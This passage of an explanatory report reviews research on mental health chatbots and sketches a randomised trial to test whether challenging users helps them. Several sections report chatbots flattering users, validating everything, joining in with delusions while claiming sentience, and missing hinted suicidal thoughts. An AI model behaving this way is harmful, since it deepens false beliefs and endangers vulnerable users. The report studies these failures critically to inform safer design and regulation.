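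People who used Ash on more days reported slightly better results, while the number of messages they sent was not reliably associated with their functioning. Ten extra days of use were associated with about 0.27 points more life satisfaction. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging regular use may therefore help people more than encouraging long conversations. The association could also arise because users whose lives are going well find it easier to keep up a routine.

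Everyone who wrote the two papers was a current or former employee of Slingshot AI, owned shares in it, or received money from it. The company benefits if customers believe they should come back often, so independent researchers should test that recommendation.

### An app alongside group therapy

A study without random assignment can still have a comparison group. Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, studied 244 patients in group CBT at five services of the British National Health Service (NHS). Therapists offered all of them the app Limbic Care for exercises between sessions. 150 patients used it, and the other 94 used ordinary worksheets.

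The two groups started with similar levels of depression and anxiety, but the app users' rate of reliable improvement was 21 percentage points higher and their recovery rate was 25 points higher. Their therapy dropout rate was 23 points lower, and they attended about two more sessions.

Patients who used the app may have been more committed from the start than those who didn't. Therapists offered the app in the first session, and a patient who already doubted that the group was worthwhile had little reason to download it. App users also attended more therapy sessions, which could account for much of their greater improvement. The app may have encouraged them to attend, which would be a benefit, but keen patients tend both to attend and to do their homework.

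Within the app group, patients who completed more exercises also attended more sessions (r = 0.46) and were more likely to show reliable improvement (r = 0.22). The researchers describe this as a dose-response relationship. But therapists assigned the exercises, so patients who stayed in therapy longer had more opportunity to complete them. By the sixth week, only 19% of app users were still doing exercises in the app.

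Habicht and colleagues estimate that the app could be worth £228 per patient, assuming it caused the whole 21-point difference in the share of patients who both improved reliably and recovered. Limbic's randomised comparison with a workbook gives good reason to doubt that assumption, because depression fell by similar amounts in both groups, although the participants were paid volunteers and not patients in group therapy. Most of Habicht and colleagues hold shares in Limbic, and they too call for a randomised trial.

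### Does confiding in a chatbot make people unhappy?

The most widely reported observational study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and this link was stronger among those more willing to share personal matters. Heavier use in general, however, was associated with higher well-being.

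The researchers also asked 237 of the participants for their chat histories and found that people's stated reasons for using a chatbot poorly predict how they use it. Only 12% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason, but 93% of those who shared their chats had at least one conversation of that kind.

The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests causation. OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, went further and stated that chatbot use had "directly led to psychological harm". The survey can't show causation, because it measured confiding and well-being at the same time. People may instead confide in chatbots because they are unhappy and have more to confide, or because they have few friends to confide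 in. The data fit this explanation too, since participants with smaller social networks were more willing to confide in chatbots.

Another difficulty is that three of the questionnaire's six topics are loneliness, social support and belonging, so someone who turned to a chatbot because they lacked friends would score low on well-being almost by definition.

The same team later tested whether confiding came before lower well-being. In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users answered a second survey about a year after the first. If confiding makes people unhappy, those who confided more at the start should have lower well-being later than others who began equally happy. The direct link was close to zero (β = −0.04, p = 0.37). There was also an indirect link, because people who confided more at the start tended to confide more a year later,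 and people who confided more at that point had lower well-being. But this indirect link accounts for only 0.02 standard deviations, and the connection between later confiding and later well-being again relies on two answers from the same survey.

In the second survey, people who confided more in chatbots also spent less time with others in person, which could explain their lower well-being. The researchers think chatbots may be displacing human company. It is just as possible that people turned to a chatbot in the evenings because they had lost touch with friends. The follow-up was also missing 63% of the original participants, who could have included those harmed most or those who no longer needed a companion. Confiding in chatbots may still lower well-being, but the year-long data support this only weakly.

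### What users themselves report

Interviews can show why people turn to a chatbot, which survey scores don't. Several of the 18 people Vecchione and colleagues studied did so because they were already isolated. One worked remotely and had few contacts, and another wanted a person to talk to but had nobody. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations without noticing. These accounts support the idea that unhappiness often comes before confiding in a chatbot, though the reverse could also be true of the same person.

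The participants who called their chatbot a "yes-man" had often tried to correct it. Some wrote standing instructions against flattery, but one man compared the continual effort to pulling on a leash. He had built a romantic companion and often chatted for hours, and he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back. He was also distressed when OpenAI changed the underlying model and the companion no longer answered as before. Another participant said the chatbot's stream of questions made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist resolved what the chatbot had made worse.

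Some users find a chatbot's agreement helpful. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users reported that ChatGPT's validation had helped them to recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives. Others described becoming dependent on praise, or losing all confidence in a project once they realised that ChatGPT praised everything.

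Noshin and colleagues found positive feelings about such behaviour in 9.96% of the discussions and negative feelings in 9.46%. These figures can't show how users in general feel, because the researchers found the posts by searching for 73 words related to flattery and agreement. The sample therefore leaves out anyone who had not noticed the behaviour or did not care to write about it. The researchers then counted positive and negative words, so a sarcastic "beautiful" can count as approval. They acknowledge that their counts are estimates.

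The accounts of real help still deserve weight. Someone whose family has always told her that a partner's violence is her own fault may need to hear that it isn't, and a chatbot that tells her so is correct as well as kind. But a chatbot that sides with every user would tell her the same thing. Readers of her post can't tell which kind she used, because the post contains only her side of the conversation.

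Researchers can partly solve this by collecting conversations along with people's accounts of them. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) interviewed 24 frequent users and collected 92 diary entries and 75 chat transcripts from them. The participants said their trust grew partly from feeling that the chatbot knew them and that they controlled the conversation. In the transcripts, the chatbots used much the same personalised, positive and persuasive language with everybody. The researchers suggest that this language builds trust but also makes it easier to forget that a machine is producing it. They recruited only people who used chatbots for support every week and took no medication for their mental health, so the study misses people who had given up on chatbots and many of the most unwell.

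### Chat logs from people with delusions

In March 2026, Moore and colleagues published an analysis of conversations between chatbots and people who had experienced delusional episodes. Vecchione and colleagues, citing this analysis alongside related work, report that chatbots presented themselves as sentient in more than a fifth of messages. They also report that the chatbots' earlier messages strongly influenced their later ones, so a distorted idea that a user raised could persist and grow. This is plausible because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own previous replies. Once it has agreed that a user has made a world-changing discovery, that agreement is part of the input for its next answer.

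The researchers chose these conversations because something had gone wrong. The data leave out people who used the same chatbots without becoming deluded, so they can't show how common such episodes are. They also can't show which features of the conversations were dangerous. If chatbots also claimed to be sentient in a fifth of their messages to people who enjoy long role-plays and remain well, that claim would not distinguish a dangerous conversation from a harmless one. Some of the users may have been falling ill before they opened the app, in which case their delusions would have shaped the conversations as well as being shaped by them.

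The logs show that chatbots have joined in with delusions over many messages when they should have questioned them or suggested help. That is a failure even if the person would have become ill anyway, just as a doctor who agrees with a patient's delusion makes a mistake whatever caused it. Developers can already use the logs to build tests for this failure. To estimate how much chatbots add to the risk of illness, researchers would need to compare these logs with those of similar people who talked to chatbots for as long and stayed well.

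### Agreement with trials and experiments

In both observational studies and randomised trials, many people feel less depressed several weeks after they start using a purpose-built chatbot. The findings differ on how much of the improvement the chatbot causes and whether using it more helps. The observational studies of Ash and Limbic Care linked more use to better results in at least some users. In the trials, longer access to Mindsurf brought no extra benefit, and the extra time people spent with Limbic Care gave them no advantage over a workbook. The trials are better evidence on this point, because motivated people can't choose to be in the group with more access.

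Users' complaints about agreeable chatbots fit the experiments, in which flattering replies made people more certain they were right. But many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the agreeable chatbot objective or fair. People who see a chatbot that way would not complain about its flattery on Reddit, so public posts probably understate how often sycophancy misleads users.

The evidence on loneliness is more mixed. Fang and colleagues also found that heavier users were lonelier, but everyone in their trial had a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day (β = −0.10), met more people in person and spent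 more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

This supports the idea that AI use can displace human company, but 84% of the participants used AI mostly to get work done. Some of them asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT. The experiment therefore can't show that confiding in a chatbot makes people lonelier. Someone like Daniel, who confides in one every evening, might respond differently to losing it.

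There is little data to compare on the most serious outcomes. Experiments on a few hundred or a few thousand mostly healthy people are too small and short to detect delusions that develop in a tiny minority over months, or suicides that a chatbot prevents. Users report both, but nobody has yet followed enough people at high risk, with and without a chatbot, to find out how often either happens.

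## What a study would need in order to show change

None of the studies described so far varied how often a chatbot challenges people and then checked, months later, whether they lived differently. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest by comparing agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots, but their study lasted three weeks. A longer trial would be expensive, though researchers have already used nearly all of its parts separately.

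### A goal the participants chose

A study could recruit adults who avoid social events and want to see more of their friends. Before anyone gets a chatbot, a researcher would phone each person, ask what they would like to be doing in six months, and write down the answer. Daniel, who says he prefers solitude, would qualify only if he told the researcher he wanted to see more of his friends.

If a study leaves out people who use chatbots for comfort and have never asked to change, its results may not apply to them. But a trial that enrolled them would test whether a chatbot can talk people into a goal they didn't choose, which is much harder to justify.

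The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, held a public meeting about mental health chatbots in November 2025. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Patricia Areán of the University of Washington advised developers to start from a clearly defined therapeutic target (in this report, avoidance) and to show that the chatbot can safely affect it before running larger trials.

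### Five groups

The team randomly assigns people to five groups. Four of them get the same generative chatbot, with the same memory, note about the person's goal and weekly prompt to plan an outing. Two versions only validate, by reflecting how the person feels about staying in. The other two also challenge, by asking how a remark fits with something the person said earlier. Within each pair, one version is warm and the other is cool and businesslike. The fifth group gets a workbook with the same planning exercise and weekly reminders.

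A study needs to test warmth separately from validation because Kirk and colleagues found that making a model friendlier can also make it more sycophantic. If researchers compared only a warm, validating chatbot with a cool, challenging one, they could not tell whether warmth or validation had affected the results.

FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), the briefing paper for the meeting, describes control treatments that take as long as the real treatment and match it in everything else except the therapeutic element. The validating chatbot is that kind of control for the challenging one. Comparing both chatbots with the workbook shows whether either is better than a cheap alternative. A waiting list would be easier to beat, and FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee felt waiting lists "may not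 be ideal".

### What to measure, and when

The primary outcome, which decides whether the trial succeeds, is the number of days in a four-week period on which a person had a planned meeting of at least half an hour with a friend or relative they don't live with. The research team texts participants each evening to ask whether they had such a meeting, and friends confirm a random sample of the meetings. Counting meetings works better than counting accepted invitations because someone getting over a fear of company may start inviting people himself.

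People can use the chatbot for eight weeks, and the four-week count ends three months later. By then the chatbot can no longer prompt anyone to go out, so a difference would have to come from something people kept from using it. Early gains may not last that long. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues that detected no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety at a three-month follow-up. However, the women who had Mindsurf were still doing better after six months.

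The team publishes this outcome before the first person joins, so that it can't be chosen to fit the results. If the team measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affected none of them, there would be a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one looked statistically significant. Symptoms, daily functioning and enjoyment of company are secondary outcomes, included because someone could go to four dinners and be miserable at all of them.

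Participants rate the working alliance after one, two, four and eight weeks, with separate scores for goals, tasks and bond. The early ratings come before most people could have changed much, so any later mediation analysis can use alliance scores that precede the change. At the same points, the team asks how hard it would be to go a few days without the chatbot and how much time people spend with others. When access ends, everyone with a chatbot in effect takes a planned break, so the team asks a week later about sleep, distress and whether they have moved to another chatbot.

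Coders who don't know which version of the chatbot they are reading then check a sample of conversations to see whether it challenged users as intended. If the "challenging" version hardly ever did, a finding of no difference would not show what effect challenge has. Baldo and colleagues' psychologists agreed poorly on what counts as a challenge, so the coders need a narrow definition and practice on pilot conversations. Software can do some of the coding. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that language models rate the guidance in a reply reliably, but that their empathy ratings are much less certain than they look and their safety ratings cannot yet replace people's.

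### How many people

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d. To detect an effect of 0.31, the average Sohn and colleagues found for depression, a study needs about 165 people in each group. But the difference between two versions of one chatbot is probably smaller than the difference between a chatbot and a typical comparison group. To detect an effect of 0.15, a study needs about 700 people in each group.

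The four chatbot groups don't need 700 people each. To test challenge, the team compares both challenging versions with both validating ones, so 350 in each group is enough, and the same 1,400 people also provide the test of warmth. Whether challenge works better from a warm chatbot is a question about an interaction, and it takes far more people:

| Question | Total in the four chatbot groups, d = 0.31 | Total, d = 0.15 |
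|---|---|---|
| Does challenge help on average? | 330 | 1,400 |
| Does warmth change the effect of challenge by this much? | 1,320 | 5,600 |

The total is four times as large because an interaction is a difference between two differences. The effect of challenge among users of the warm versions is estimated from only half the people, which doubles its variance, and subtracting the effect among users of the cool versions doubles it again.

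The therapists interviewed in Bern thought that a good relationship makes challenge bearable, which would mean that the effect of challenge depends on the relationship. A trial with 1,400 chatbot users is just about large enough to detect a complete reversal, in which challenge helps by 0.15 in the warm version and does harm by 0.15 in the cool one, a gap of 0.30. The average effect would then be zero, so the team should report the effect in each version as well as the average.

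With 350 people in the workbook group, the trial needs 1,750 in all. If a quarter drop out before the final count, the team has to recruit about 2,330. Kirk and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues each recruited more than 2,000 British adults, so this is feasible, though it is harder if everyone must have a particular problem. Adjusting for how often people went out before the trial would reduce the number needed by about a quarter if that count has a correlation of 0.5 with the final one. No adjustment fully makes up for dropouts, who may have done worse than the rest, so the team should pay people to answer the final questions whether or not they used the chatbot.

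### Updates, other chatbots and blinding

This trial could easily take a year from first recruit to last follow-up, and a commercial model may change or disappear in that time. Researchers often pay little attention to this. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested closed models without giving enough detail to identify the version.

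The safest course is to run a model with downloadable weights on the team's own servers, where a company can't update it remotely. A team that needs a commercial model can ask for a fixed version and record which version produced each reply. If the provider withdraws that version anyway, all four groups should switch on the same day so that the timing of the update doesn't favour one group. The update might still make the model better or worse at challenging people, so the coders would have to check the versions again.

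The tested model will probably be out of date by the time the results appear. A company that wants to apply the results to a newer model should at least show that its model challenges people as often as the tested one did, and in the same way. The FDA allows something similar for other devices through predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes in advance. At the November meeting, Areán said that if a chatbot develops new therapeutic strategies, researchers should test them in separate trials.

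Participants can also open ChatGPT whenever they like. Someone whose trial chatbot asks awkward questions may go there for reassurance, and someone in the workbook group may go there for company. If this shrank the true difference between the two groups by a third, the team would need 2.25 times as many people to detect it, or about 1,600 per group instead of 700. Forbidding other chatbots would be hard to enforce and would make the trial less like ordinary life. It is better to ask participants every week whether they use other chatbots, and to compare the groups as originally assigned, because people who seek reassurance elsewhere probably differ from the other participants.

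Blinding means keeping people from knowing which treatment they are getting. Law360 reported that the FDA's Pamela Scott asked the committee how to do this in a chatbot study. Participants will know whether they have a workbook or a chatbot, so a comparison between the two will always include some effect of expectation. But the team can truthfully tell the chatbot users that it is comparing several conversational styles, without saying which one it expects to work. It should ask them in the first week how much they expect to improve, and at the end which style they think they had. The staff who phone friends to confirm meetings don't need to know which group anyone is in.

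### Harm and when to stop

Sohn and colleagues found that most chatbot trials reported no data from systematic safety monitoring. In this trial, the team asks all five groups the same questions every two weeks about thoughts of self-harm, unusual beliefs, serious arguments and worsening symptoms. If the team relied on complaints, it would hear mostly about chatbots, because few people would think to blame a workbook if they felt worse.

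The trial should also count the participants who got worse, though it could miss rare harms. If none of 1,400 chatbot users experiences a particular kind of harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 470 (roughly 3 ÷ 1,400, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

The FDA committee also wanted trials to report false-negative rates for safety events, the share of dangerous moments that the software misses. Researchers can't calculate that share from flagged conversations alone, so people also have to read some that the software passed as safe. If 1,400 people wrote as much as Therabot's users, reading everything, as Therabot's team did, would mean reading about 364,000 messages. It would take less work to read everything at first, then all flagged conversations and a random sample of the others.

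An independent board reviews the harms on set dates and can stop one version or the whole trial. The team has to write the stopping rules beforehand, because checking the accumulating data five times at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 14% chance of finding a difference that isn't there. The board should therefore require stronger evidence at each review to stop for benefit. It can reasonably stop for serious harm on weaker evidence, because wrongly stopping a harmless version does less damage than continuing a dangerous one.

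There is a case for letting software challenge people in distress when no clinician is present, because millions already confide in chatbots without one and nobody knows whether steady validation is safer. Chandra and colleagues showed three mental health practitioners transcripts of simulated conversations, and all three found the "validation spirals" concerning, with an average severity of 3.8 out of 5. The validating versions of a chatbot therefore need safeguards too.

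But an existing risk doesn't justify adding another. Participants should agree in advance to being challenged and be able to switch the challenges off for a day. If someone seems to be in danger, every version should drop the exercise and direct them to human help, and a clinician should be on call. The team could exclude people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts, but the FDA committee preferred few exclusions because these people will use the product once it is on sale. The team could reconcile the two by following the committee's other suggestion, to begin under clinicians' oversight and loosen it in steps. It would have every conversation read for a first group of perhaps 100 people, and widen the entry rules only if that went well.

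### How this compares with published frameworks

A common framework has three tiers: bench tests with scripted scenarios, pilot studies of whether people will use the product, and efficacy trials that measure symptoms. Chandra and colleagues report that 77% of studies of chatbots based on language models remain in the first tier. Starting there makes sense, since nobody should give 2,000 people a chatbot that fails a scripted crisis. But passing a bench test doesn't show whether people will use the chatbot or whether their symptoms will improve.

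*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental health conversations and found the leading ones statistically tied. The three language models used as judges ranked the 20 almost identically, so the tie probably isn't due to erratic scoring. A company would learn little from such a test about which leading model would get users to leave the house.

Newer bench tests use longer conversations. *MindEval* (2025), which scores language models on whole simulated therapy conversations, found that they struggled on every quality it measured. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* proposes five things to check, from whether a chatbot follows the treatment protocol to whether it works equally well for different groups of people. All five concern the chatbot, so a product could do well on them without its users changing.

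In April 2026, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues proposed in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (*JMIR Mental Health*) that assessments of chatbot safety should move from end points to trajectories. This is persuasive for safety, because scores for single replies miss both validation spirals and the gradual drift into reliance that Vecchione and colleagues described. But a trial still needs an end point to judge benefit. Given eight weeks of curves, researchers could nearly always find a stretch in which the version they favoured was ahead. The trial described here uses one fixed count to judge benefit and repeated measurements to spot people who are getting worse.

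The FDA committee's requests are closer to this design than either framework is. The committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. Members wanted studies to compare it with more than a waiting list and to measure functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores. For versions sold without a prescription, they wanted independent investigators to run good trials over a substantial period. They also wanted companies to monitor products after release for overuse and changes in the model's performance.

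The FDA has not yet turned this advice into rules. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper covers generative AI devices across all of medicine and takes a different approach, modelled loosely on how clinicians earn their credentials. A device would first pass benchmarks, and its maker would then confirm its competence in clinical settings. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five ways to confirm competence, from analysing past cases to running prospective studies, and notes that not every device would need a prospective study.

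For chatbots that treat depression or anxiety, measuring competence would be a weak substitute for measuring outcomes, because a competent session may change nothing in the user's life. Human therapists also qualify without proving that their patients recover, but they are trained in treatments tested in trials, and a supervisor can ask them how a patient they saw last month is doing.

The FDA is also considering "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release, as quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). This trade makes sense for detecting rare harms, but it looks poor for establishing benefit because monitoring has no comparison group. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen objected to leaving changes in a model's behaviour to post-release monitoring and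 argued that companies should have to address them before approval.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy may be months or years away. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. None of this is likely to affect Daniel's chatbot soon, because the committee's meeting dealt only with products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a mental health condition, and his is a general assistant offered without any such promise.

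### What a company or a reader can learn for less

A company with many users can run the most useful part of the trial cheaply. It probably already compares versions of its product on random groups of users. It could take the users who consent and have set themselves a goal, and for a random half of them give the chatbot one extra instruction about challenging users. A month later it would email both groups, including people who had stopped using the app, and ask on how many days in the past week they had met a friend. With 700 answers from each group, it could detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The answers would be self-reported and many people would ignore the email, but the company would have assigned the versions at random.

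After release, the company can ask new users the same question each month and look for drops when the model changes. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* also recommends watching for outcomes that decline across versions. A drop might have other causes, such as a change in who signs up, but it would be a good reason to read some conversations.

A small team without users can simulate them. Chandra and colleagues searched for failures this way on a single graphics processor, in four hours for each set-up. They found that all three chatbots missed suicidal thoughts when the simulated user only hinted at them over several turns. Such a test can give a team good reason to hold a product back, but it can't show that the product helps anyone. For the price of a few interviews, the team could also follow real users for a month. Only eight people kept diaries in Vecchione and colleagues'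 study, which was enough to learn what to ask in a larger one.

Readers of a published trial can look up its registration to check whether the headline outcome is the one the researchers named beforehand. If the paper doesn't identify the model's version, readers can't tell whether the product on sale today is the one the researchers tested.

Someone who isn't in crisis can run a small, free experiment to test the chatbot's effect on himself. Daniel could write eight weeks on slips of paper, draw four at random, and not use the chatbot in those weeks. Dinner invitations are too rare to count, so he might count the days on which he contacted a friend. If each of the four weeks without the chatbot had more such days than any of the four with it, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1 in 70. The result wouldn't be proof, because he would know which week was which and a habit from one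 week could carry over into the next.
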